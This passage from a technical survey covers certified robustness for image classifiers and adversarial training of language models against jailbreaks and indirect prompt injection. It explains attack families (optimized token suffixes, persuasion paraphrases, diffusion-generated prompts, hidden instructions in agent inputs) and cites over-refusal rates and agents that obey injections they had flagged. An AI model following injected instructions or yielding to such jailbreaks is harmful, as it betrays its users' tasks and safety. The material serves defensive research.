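The paper's third setting replaces the attacker used in training with a real one that attacks the deployed model. Whenever an attack succeeds, the defender sees the altered input, obtains its correct label and updates the model. The Littlestone dimension again limits the total number of successful attacks. This setting suits a spam filter, which can miss some messages and learn from them, far better than a system in which the first successful attack could do serious harm.

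## Replacing the search with a proof

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes an error on MNIST that PGD missed. PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts couldn't make a small network misclassify one handwritten 8 at a radius of 0.1, but an exhaustive search found a change within that radius that made the network classify it as a 2.

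A proof approaches the inner maximum from above. It computes a number $U$ that the loss can't exceed anywhere in the perturbation set:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; U(\theta, x, y)$$

If $U$ is below $\log 2$, the network classifies every member of the set correctly. Calculating $U$ does not involve any attack, so the guarantee holds against every attack that stays inside the set, including attacks not yet invented, but it does not cover inputs outside the set.

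### Interval bound propagation

*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) is the simplest way to compute such a bound. It replaces every number in the network with a range that must contain it, and works out the ranges layer by layer. For the one-input network,

$$m(d) = 1 - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d+0.2) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-d-0.6)$$

and changes of up to 0.5, the steps are:

1. The input $d$ lies between $-0.5$ and $0.5$.
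2. So $d+0.2$ lies between $-0.3$ and $0.7$, and $-d-0.6$ lies between $-1.1$ and $-0.1$.
3. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the range of its output. The first ReLU outputs between 0 and 0.7, and the second always outputs 0.
4. The margin is lowest when both outputs are highest, so it is at least $1 - 0.5\times 0.7 - 4\times 0 = 0.65$.

The bound is positive, so IBP certifies the input at this radius. Larger radii give different results:

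| Radius | Highest output, first ReLU | Highest output, second ReLU | IBP bound on the margin | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

At a radius of 0.8 the input is safe, but IBP can't certify it because, as in the branch-and-bound example, the bound combines the highest outputs of both ReLUs, which occur at opposite ends of the range. A negative bound therefore doesn't prove that there is an error. At a radius of 1 there is an error, but we can't tell this case from the previous one by the bound alone.

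In a larger network, each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds constants $b$. If the input ranges have centres $c$ and half-widths $r$, the output ranges have centres $Wc+b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ is $W$ with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

The overestimates grow quickly with depth. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found that most layers of this kind widen the ranges by a factor of 10 to 100. Even if each one widened them only tenfold and the ReLU layers in between each halved them, seven layers would widen them more than 100,000 times. IBP therefore proves practically nothing about a deep network trained in the ordinary way.

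### Tighter bounds from straight lines

IBP gives a loose bound at 0.8 because it loses track of the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same $d$. *Linear relaxations* keep that connection by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. If a ReLU's input $u$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $h$, its output never rises above the line that joins its two end points:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u) \le \frac{h}{h-l}(u-l)$$

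At a radius of 0.8, this gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(d+0.2) \le 0.625(d+0.8)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-d-0.6) \le 0.125(0.8-d)$. Substituting both into the margin gives

$$m(d) \ge 0.35 + 0.1875\,d$$

which is lowest at $d=-0.8$, where it equals 0.2. This is the true minimum, so the relaxation certifies the input that IBP could not.

Linear bounds are exact here because both ReLUs lower the margin. The margin is therefore lowest at an end of the range, where the lines touch the ReLUs. Other networks also contain ReLUs that raise the margin, which need lines that bound them from below. For example, $0.3 + \mathrm{ReLU}(d) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d+0.5)$ never falls below 0.05 for $d$ between $-1$ and $1$, but DeepZ, a common linear relaxation, gives a lower bound of $-0.2$, and IBP gives $-0.45$. The exact solvers described earlier close such gaps by splitting the range, but this takes much more computation.

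### Training on the bound

Certified training makes the bound part of the training loss. Gowal and colleagues' 2018 method takes the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label, and computes the cross-entropy of these scores. By the end of training, this loss and the ordinary loss have equal weight. The radius starts at zero and grows slowly, because training is unstable otherwise.

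For the one-input network with coefficients $a$ and $b$, the IBP bound at a radius of 1 is $1 - 1.2a - 0.4b$. Starting from $a=0.5$ and $b=4$, one training step on this bound with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers $b$ to 3.85. PGD training never changed $b$ when its search started from $d=0$, but the bound includes $b$ directly, so training on it needs no search.

The same step also lowers $a$ from 0.5 to 0.04, although $a=0.5$ did not make the network vulnerable. The network is robust whenever $a$ is below 0.83 and $b$ is below 2.5, but IBP can certify it only if $1.2a+0.4b$ is below 1. A network with $a=0.5$ and $b=2$ is robust but fails that test. In a real network, the suppressed coefficients may help distinguish classes, so training on a loose bound lowers ordinary accuracy. Researchers call this *over-regularisation*.

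IBP training is fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the data took Gowal and colleagues 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD training, and 1.5 seconds with ordinary training. The otherwise loose IBP bound also becomes tight on networks trained this way. On CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.6% of the test images, and an exact solver raised this only to 32.0%.

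IBP training greatly reduced accuracy on harder data. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the IBP-trained network classified 16.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 51.2% for an ordinarily trained network. The IBP-trained network's certified accuracy at a radius of 1/255 was 6.1%.

#### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Researchers repeatedly found that training with tighter bounds gave worse networks, even though a tighter bound should reduce over-regularisation. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with different bounds and measured certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3. They scored each bound's tightness by how much it could certify on an ordinarily trained network, so a higher score means a tighter bound.

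| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so the best network it could certify is at least as good as the best one IBP could certify, but training did not find that network.

Jovanović and colleagues trace the failure to two properties of the training loss. One is that some of these bounds are discontinuous. For example, when a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive, CROWN bounds its output from below by 0 if the input range reaches at least as far below zero as above it, and otherwise by the input itself. If the range is $-1$ to $0.99$, the lower bound is 0. If a tiny change to the weights moves the upper end to $1.01$, the lower bound can fall to $-1$. The gradient just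 before the jump does not reflect it.

The other property is sensitivity. In DeepZ, the slopes of the lines depend on the weights, so the bound changes with the weights in a complicated way that gradients approximate poorly. IBP has neither problem. The explanation fits all five bounds, but it hasn't yet led to a simple remedy because attempts to repair one property often made another worse.

### Combining attacks with bounds

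Attacks underestimate the worst-case loss and IBP overestimates it, so several methods aim for something in between. SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, bounds only a small part of the perturbation set:

1. Run PGD to find a damaging input.
2. Draw a small box around it, with a radius equal to a fraction $\lambda$ of the full one, and shift the box if necessary so that it stays inside the perturbation set.
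3. Compute the IBP bound over this box and train on it.

With $\lambda=1$ this is IBP training, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero it becomes ordinary adversarial training. In the one-input network with a radius of 1 and $\lambda=0.1$, a search that ends at $d=-1$ gives the box from $-1$ to $-0.8$ and a bound of $-0.6$, which is the true minimum. But a search that ends at $d=1$ gives the box from $0.8$ to $1$ and a bound of $0.4$, so training again misses the error.

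SABR's training loss is therefore not a guaranteed upper bound. This doesn't weaken the final certificates, because a separate verifier checks the finished network over the whole perturbation set. But that verifier needs to be more precise than IBP. As Müller and colleagues shrank the box, the share of images that IBP could certify fell quickly, while the share that a branch-and-bound verifier could certify rose at first.

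They also used IBP ranges on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 2/255, to count the ReLUs that might be either on or off somewhere in the perturbation set. The share was 65.5% after PGD training, 3.7% after SABR and 1.2% after IBP training. A branch-and-bound solver may have to consider both states of every uncertain ReLU, so there are far more cases to check in the PGD-trained network. This helps to explain why adversarially trained networks are hard to prove robust.

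*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS, which divides the network instead of the perturbation set. IBP computes ranges for the outputs of the first part of the network, and PGD then searches those ranges for the values that cause the highest loss in the second part. The ranges are too wide, which overestimates the worst-case loss, and the search can miss the worst values, which underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. On a small network, SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's.

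The simplest hybrid takes a weighted average. If $m_{\text{attack}}$ is the margin that an attack reaches and $m_{\text{IBP}}$ is the lower bound, the method CC-IBP computes the loss from

$$(1-\alpha)\,m_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, m_{\text{IBP}}$$

In the one-input network with a radius of 1, PGD from $d=0$ reaches 0.4 and the IBP bound is $-1.2$. Averaging the two with a weight of $\alpha=0.625$ on the bound gives exactly the true minimum of $-0.6$. Nobody knows the right weight for a real network, so developers choose it by trial. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) calls a loss *expressive* if it moves continuously from the attack loss at $\alpha=0$ to the bound at $\alpha=1$. The attack can need little compute, since most experiments in that paper used a single FGSM step from a random start.

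More recent work trains a network to imitate a teacher network. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, first trains one network adversarially, then trains a second to imitate its internal signals while also lowering an expressive loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which instead trains the student to give a perturbed image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one, and adds the IBP loss.

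The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target for the difference between two labels' scores. If the teacher assigns the labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the student only has to separate their scores by $\log 8$, or about 2.1. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such target, because it keeps falling as the correct label's score rises further above the others. Melis and colleagues suggest that having a finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP.

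### Randomized smoothing

All the bounds so far have to pass through every layer of the network, which limits how large it can be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, treat the network as a black box and build a new classifier on top of it:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every pixel value.
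2. Run the original network on each copy and count the labels.
3. Return the most common label, or abstain if its lead could be due to chance.

The idea is that a small adversarial change makes little difference among much larger random ones. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

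$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the result of the vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a Gaussian variable falls with probability $p$.

The proof identifies the network that would lose the most votes when the image moves by $\delta$, among all networks with the same $p_A$. With two labels, this is a network whose classes meet at a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Its share of correct votes falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $\|\delta\|_2$ reaches $R$. Since such a network exists, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote probabilities alone.

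For the one-input network with $\sigma=0.5$, suppose the formula for $m$ also applies outside the range from $-1$ to $1$. The network then errs below $-0.85$ and above $1.8$, and noise around $d=0$ lands there about 4.5% of the time. So $p_A = 0.955$, $p_B=0.045$ and

$$R = 0.5 \times 1.70 = 0.85$$

For a real network, nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies and use a lower limit that is too high at most 0.1% of the time. In the example, this would typically reduce the radius to about 0.84. Each certificate is therefore statistical, and up to about ten in 10,000 could be false. Using 100,000 copies also caps the radius at about $3.8\sigma$, even if they all receive the same label.

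The certificate applies to the vote, not the original network, so a deployed system has to run the vote on every image. Certifying one image with a 2018 graphics card took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also make the system abstain by pushing an image close to the certified radius, although this can't change the winning label.

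Smoothing works with a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy photographs and certified 49% of test images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. At a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%, and that network's accuracy on unaltered images was 44%. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change 1,000 pixels by about 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

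### How much accuracy a proof costs

These are results for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. The first row is the leading RobustBench network as of April 2026, and Melis and colleagues report the others:

| Network | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench leader | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |
| AD-CERT's teacher, trained with PGD | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
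| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| IBP | 48.51% | – | 35.28% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |

SortNet, from 2022, has the highest certified accuracy. Its design guarantees that its scores can't change by more than the largest change to any pixel value, so it needs no search through ReLU patterns. It does less well at smaller radii. At 2/255, for example, it certifies 56.94% of images, while AD-CERT certifies 65.08%.

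The best accuracy under attack is 33 points above the best certified accuracy, but the two figures come from very different networks. The RobustBench leader used 300 million synthetic images, whereas AD-CERT and its teacher share a seven-layer design and trained only on the standard CIFAR-10 images. The teacher's accuracy under attack is only about six points above AD-CERT's certified accuracy. Most of the 33-point gap therefore seems to come from scale and data, which researchers have not yet been able to exploit in certified training.

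Two of the obstacles were described earlier. IBP ranges widen with every layer, so a deeper network needs stronger regularisation to keep them narrow. The verifier also runs out of time on networks trained without bounds. The teacher's "about 0%" means the solver could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each, though many of them may well be robust. Ten images are too few for a firm estimate, since a network with 25% certified accuracy would give the same result about one time in eighteen.

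Even with the design held fixed, certification lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 20 points. At a radius of 2/255, the drop was smaller, from 88.67% for the teacher to 79.21% for AD-CERT. In exchange, the proofs leave little uncertainty about robust accuracy, which for AD-CERT at 8/255 must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%.

Progress at the larger radius has been slow. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.0% of images in 2018, and eight years later the best ReLU network in the comparison certifies 35.8%. Hybrids have helped much more at 2/255, where IBP reaches 55.99% and AD-CERT is nine points higher.

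The smallest reported improvements may be due to chance. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that repeating the same training with different random seeds changes certified robustness by more than most published gains. Networks that did well on one test set also didn't always keep their lead on a second. At 8/255, AD-CERT leads the next-best ReLU network by 0.3 points, but Melis and colleagues' own figure for AD-CERT differs by 0.24 points between two comparisons.

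Smoothing doesn't close the gap on this perturbation set. The $\ell_2$ set of radius 2 contains every $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 8/255, so a certificate at that radius covers them all. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 12.5% certified accuracy at this radius for a smoothing-based CIFAR-10 network. Methods that target $\ell_\infty$ changes directly reach 35% to 40%.

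### Certificates for several norms

A certificate for one norm implies little about another. A proof for $\ell_\infty$ changes up to 8/255 covers $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ changes only up to the same radius. For $\ell_2$, that is less than a quarter of 36/255, the smallest radius researchers usually test on CIFAR-10. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) calls it a misconception that training for one norm will protect against the other because their perturbation sets overlap.

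Only the first step of IBP depends on the norm. If a unit in the first layer has weights $w$, an $\ell_\infty$ change of size $\epsilon$ can shift its input by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and an $\ell_2$ change by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_2$. After that, the ranges pass through the network as before. An image counts towards *union certified accuracy* only if the proof succeeds for every norm. The 2024 paper's method, CURE, trains on bounds for both norms together, and its networks generalised better across norms than networks trained for a single norm.

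Some certified designs can be robust to only one type of perturbation at a time, as Müller and colleagues point out for SortNet. Even when a model has a separate certificate for each of two types, an attacker who combines them in one image can produce an input that neither certificate covers, so that case needs its own proof.

### Errors in the certifier

Like exact solvers, the software that issues certificates can be wrong because it uses approximations. *Lipschitz* certificates, for instance, compute the radius by dividing the margin by an estimate of the fastest rate at which it can change. The one-input network has a margin of 0.9 at $d=0$ and a steepest slope of 4, so no change smaller than $0.9/4 = 0.225$ can cause an error. If the software underestimated the slope as 1, it would certify a radius of 0.9, although errors begin at $d=-0.85$.

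Real certifiers can make this mistake because many estimate the rate by *power iteration*, which approaches the true value from below. Stopping early therefore makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration as an alternative, which is safe to stop at any time because it approaches the true value from above.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that an attacker could exploit such flaws in existing software. In one demonstration, which Brau and colleagues describe, a certifier declared 98.42% of the MNIST test images robust at a radius of 1.58, but an even larger share had adversarial examples within that radius. Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about its programs, and proved that their code issues only valid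 certificates.

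## Language models: searching over text

Every certificate in the previous section covers the inputs within some distance of an original. Such proofs don't help much with a chatbot that should refuse to assist with a crime, because no simple distance measures whether two prompts make the same request. Changing one word can make a harmful question harmless, and a person can ask the same harmful question in entirely different words.

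Text is also discrete. A language model reads *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD relies on small steps, but there are no intermediate values between tokens. An attacker who appends 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about $10^{90}$ strings to choose from.

A chatbot fails by producing harmful content rather than a wrong label. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes the requirement as output safety, which must hold whatever the prompt. A prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse is called a *jailbreak*. A jailbreak needn't resemble any original prompt, so the perturbation set is in effect everything a person could type. Researchers usually use another language model to judge which replies are harmful, and it makes mistakes.

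Adversarial training needs a narrower target. It usually starts from a list of harmful requests, each with an example of a harmful reply, $y_{\text{harm}}$, and a refusal, $y_{\text{safe}}$. The attack searches a set $\mathcal{N}(x)$ of altered versions of the request $x$ for the one that makes the harmful reply most probable:

$$\hat x = \arg\max_{x'\in\mathcal{N}(x)} \log P_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x')$$

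Training then minimizes a loss with three parts, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024:

$$\log P_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid \hat x)\;-\;\log P_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid \hat x)\;-\;\log P_\theta(y_{\text{u}}\mid x_{\text{u}})$$

The first part makes the harmful reply less likely and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third uses ordinary conversations, with prompts $x_{\text{u}}$ and replies $y_{\text{u}}$, because a model that refused everything would do very well on the first two.

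The harmful reply in this formula is only a stand-in for what an attacker wants. A prompt can elicit a harmful answer that is worded quite differently, so even an exact search could miss failures.

### What each method searches

The main training methods differ in their choice of $\mathcal{N}(x)$. R2D2, also from Mazeika and colleagues, appends a string of tokens to the request and keeps improving the string during training. This is the closest counterpart to PGD training, and it is slow. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) reports that R2D2 took more than 100 GPU-hours for a model with seven billion parameters.

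PAP-AT, one of the baselines in that paper, searches over paraphrases instead. Another language model rewrites each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the model being trained learns to refuse the rewritten request. Generating the paraphrases costs less than a dollar per training run.

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes small changes to these numbers instead of changing the tokens. PGD can search for these changes because embeddings, unlike tokens, can vary continuously.

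However, most of the altered embeddings don't correspond to any text. Suppose an embedding were a single number and the vocabulary had three words, at 0, 1 and 2. With a radius of 0.4 around the first word, CAT would train on inputs such as 0.3, which no user can type, but not on the words at 1 and 2.

*Latent adversarial training* (LAT) makes the same kind of change to the signals in the network's hidden layers. Researchers have also used it to remove hidden triggers from models.

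Dékány and colleagues' own method, MixAT, combines paraphrases with embedding changes. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of a request, MixAT searches

$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

where $x'+\delta$ stands for the embeddings of the paraphrase plus a small change. By default it does this for half of the training batches and perturbs the original requests in the other half. A simpler variant, DualAT, trains on paraphrases and on embedding changes but never applies both to the same request.

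### Robust to one kind of attack at a time

Dékány and colleagues tested these methods on Zephyr-7B, an open model with little safety training. They used 40 harmful requests, both without an attack and with six kinds of attack. The union success rate covers all seven conditions. The last column gives each model's refusal rate on 250 harmless requests, many of which sound harmful.

| Training | Token strings | Paraphrases | Human-written jailbreaks | Union success rate | Harmless requests refused |
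|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 1.2% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| PAP-AT | 55.0% | 2.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 6.0% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| DualAT | 10.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 52.8% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 26.0% |
| MixAT with some token strings | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 43.6% |

R2D2 blocks every token string, the attack it was trained on, but lets through almost two thirds of the paraphrases. PAP-AT, which was trained on paraphrases, is weak against token strings instead. An attacker who can try every attack succeeds on 31 of the 40 requests against each model, so a developer who tested each model only with its own training attack would have badly overestimated the robustness of both.

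In this table, CAT stops most token-string attacks, even though it trained only on inputs that nobody can type. The attack used in training and the token-string attacks both follow the model's gradients, which may be why robustness carries over between them. Robustness carries over much less to paraphrases, which a language model writes without using those gradients.

MixAT has a much lower union rate than R2D2, PAP-AT and CAT, although its training included no token-string attacks. But the test used 40 requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. MixAT's 15% is six requests, while the text of the paper gives 12.5%, or five. If the 40 requests were a random sample, six failures would be compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 30%. Chance could explain MixAT's three-request lead over DualAT, but not its far larger lead over R2D2.

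A model can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses too much. The model trained with R2D2 refused two thirds of the harmless requests. After MixAT training, Zephyr-7B refused 26% of them and Meta's Llama3-8B refused 60%, up from only 2% before training. The developer can adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness afterwards by scaling the changes that training made to the weights. For MixAT on Zephyr-7B, applying between half and all of the change kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness.

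LAT did poorly here, but the test may have been unfair. No LAT version of Zephyr-7B was available, so Dékány and colleagues trained two. One had a union rate of 97.5%. The other had a union rate of 52.5%, but its score on a four-option knowledge test fell to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. For Llama3-8B, the version released by LAT's developers had a union rate of 40%, compared with 67.5% for the version Dékány and colleagues trained with the public code.

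As with images, the hardest examples change as the model trains. When Dékány and colleagues generated all of MixAT's training attacks against the original model, before training began, the union rate roughly doubled, to 25% for Zephyr-7B and 52.5% for Llama3-8B.

Even a small amount of searching over tokens greatly slows training. In the last row of the table, token strings made up 10% of the training examples, and each search ran for 100 steps instead of the 500 used in testing. Training time on one graphics card still rose from about two hours to 16.

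### Poor search and poor coverage

Chatbots that resist optimized attacks often give in to a request that someone has merely translated or put into the past tense. Hu and colleagues argue that training leaves two separate errors, and that most research has worked on only one of them. Let $\rho$ be the average worst-case loss over all the prompts people might use, $\hat\rho$ the same average over the prompts in the training set, and $\hat\rho_A$ the average that attack $A$ finds there. Then

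$$\rho-\hat\rho_A \;=\; \underbrace{(\rho-\hat\rho)}_{\text{poor coverage}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\hat\rho-\hat\rho_A)}_{\text{poor search}}$$

If these losses were 3.0, 1.0 and 0.8, a perfect search around every training prompt would close only 0.2 of the 2.2 gap. The other 2.0 would come from prompts far from the training set.

Image classifiers also have a coverage error, but it could be larger for chatbots. Hu and colleagues' training set describes only 100 harmful behaviours, and people can ask for each of them in countless ways.

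*Distributional Adversarial Training* (DAT) generates more of these prompts. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, which makes it hard to produce a prompt that fits a given reply. A *diffusion language model* can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so DAT gives it a harmful reply and uses it to generate prompts that could have led to that reply. From 1,000 candidates per behaviour, DAT keeps the 16 that work best against the model being trained, then applies CAT's embedding changes to each. The generated prompts reduce the coverage error, and the embedding changes reduce the search error.

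Hu and colleagues tested DAT on Llama3-8B with 100 harmful requests from another benchmark. They included a new attack that also uses a diffusion model to generate prompts:

| Training | Token strings | Automated rewriting | Random edits | Diffusion prompts | Union success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 34.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 53.6% |
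| MixAT with token strings | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 54.4% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 46.4% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 53.6% |

MixAT would have looked very robust without the new diffusion attack. The other three attacks in the table and the plain request, which worked 1% of the time, could together have broken at most 10% of the requests. Adding the diffusion attack raised the union rate to 77%. Dékány and colleagues had measured 15% for the same variant on the same base model, but they used different requests, attacks and judging, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

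The table also supports the split into two errors. CAT searches around the original prompts and fails against diffusion prompts. Training on diffusion prompts without embedding changes fixes most of that weakness but leaves the model vulnerable to random edits. Each method alone has a union rate of 88%, and combining them lowers it to 36%.

DAT's lead over MixAT is harder to interpret because it comes from the diffusion attack, and DAT trained on prompts from the same kind of generator, much as R2D2 trained on token strings. MixAT had not trained on this kind of attack. On the other attacks, DAT does no better than MixAT overall. A fair comparison would need a kind of attack that neither method had trained on, but the main results don't include translation or the past tense, the two examples that motivated the work. The diffusion attack exposed a real weakness in MixAT, but it is still unknown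 whether DAT has a similar weakness to other attacks.

Another experiment suggests that the choice of training prompts matters more than their number. The diffusion attack succeeded 54% of the time after training on one effective diffusion prompt per behaviour, and 22% after training on 16 such prompts. After training on the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000, it succeeded 61% of the time.

Hu and colleagues also prove that the average worst-case loss over diffusion prompts differs from the true average by at most $2M\varepsilon$. Here $M$ is the largest possible loss, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the generator's prompts for a given reply differ in distribution from the prompts people would naturally write. But nobody has measured $\varepsilon$, and log-probability losses have no natural upper limit $M$. More importantly, the theorem is about an average over likely prompts, but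 an attacker can choose an unlikely one.

DAT raised Llama3-8B's refusal rate on harmless requests from 34.0% to 53.6%. The rate is about the same with CAT and MixAT, so DAT's extra robustness to diffusion prompts did not come with more refusals than theirs. The 34.0% starting rate is far above the 2% that Dékány and colleagues report for the same model, so the two groups must have measured refusals differently.

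### Instructions hidden in data

A chatbot can often respond to an attack by refusing, but refusing may not be an option for an *agent*, a model that acts through tools such as email or a web browser. In an indirect *prompt injection*, the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a message. The user's task is still legitimate, so the agent should ignore the hidden instruction and finish the task.

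*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several published defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. It tested them against fixed attacks, which are written in advance, and adaptive attacks, which revise their text after seeing the defended agent's response. The highest success rate against each defence, averaged over the defences, was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

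Adaptation probably explains only part of the difference. The fixed attacks ran on 420 test cases, while the adaptive ones ran on 40 because they take much more computation. He et al. chose those 40 from cases in which an injection had already succeeded against the undefended model, so they were easier to attack. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

One response is to train on adaptive attacks. He et al. generated these with an attacker model that learned by trial and error, with a reward for each successful injection. Once the attacker found an injection that worked, it mostly produced variations on it, and its examples ended up concentrated on two templates. After training on these examples together with fixed attacks, Qwen3-4B became more vulnerable to one unseen family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The model also completed fewer ordinary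 tasks, 49.5% compared with 61.9%.

The training still lowered the average attack success rate across all five unseen families, from 33.3% to 19.6%. But two of those families were the templates that the attacker had settled on, which may account for much of the improvement.

He and colleagues therefore changed the attacker's reward. In their method, RETA, another language model summarizes the strategy behind each injection, and the system compares that summary with a catalogue of known strategies. The attacker gets an extra reward if the catalogue explains the new injection poorly. The defender then trains on the successful injections and earns rewards for ignoring the hidden instruction, completing the user's task, and reasoning, before each action, about whether the action follows from that task.

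The next table separates these ingredients. The adaptive attack is a genetic search, which keeps and modifies the most successful injections.

| Defender's training on Qwen3-4B | Unseen fixed attacks | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Fixed attacks only | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| Generated, varied attacks | 4.2% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
| Full RETA | 2.9% | 7.5% | 60.8% |

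Generated attacks were clearly better training data than fixed ones. Variety may not be the reason, because the generated attacks had also adapted to the model and may simply have been stronger. In a more direct test, the attacker was run with and without the reward for variety, and a new defender was trained after every 50 steps. Over the run, an unseen attack's success rate against these defenders fell from 50% to 20% with the reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. These trends suggest that variety helps, but the final success rates differ by only five percentage points.

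Six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA in seven of 240 attempts, an average rate of 2.92%. The genetic search alone broke three of the 40 cases, so the share of cases broken by at least one attack must lie between 7.5% and 17.5%. Under adaptive attack, the model completed 55.8% of user tasks with RETA, compared with 69.2% with the best earlier defence.

In some of the remaining failures, the agent correctly wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. He and colleagues suggest that this survives training because the rewards for security depend on how the whole task turns out, not on whether each action matches the reasoning before it.

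### Training the attacker alongside the defender

In *self-play*, an attacker model and a defender model train against each other, so the attacks should get harder as the defender improves. This resembles A², the learned attacker for images, except that the attacker writes text.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way at Microsoft and compared the result with two earlier self-play methods. The middle columns give the success rates of two fixed collections of prompts:

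| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks shared online | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 36.6% | 17.2% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 10.3% | 18.8% |
| AdvGRPO (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 4.7% | 24.0% | 6.4% |

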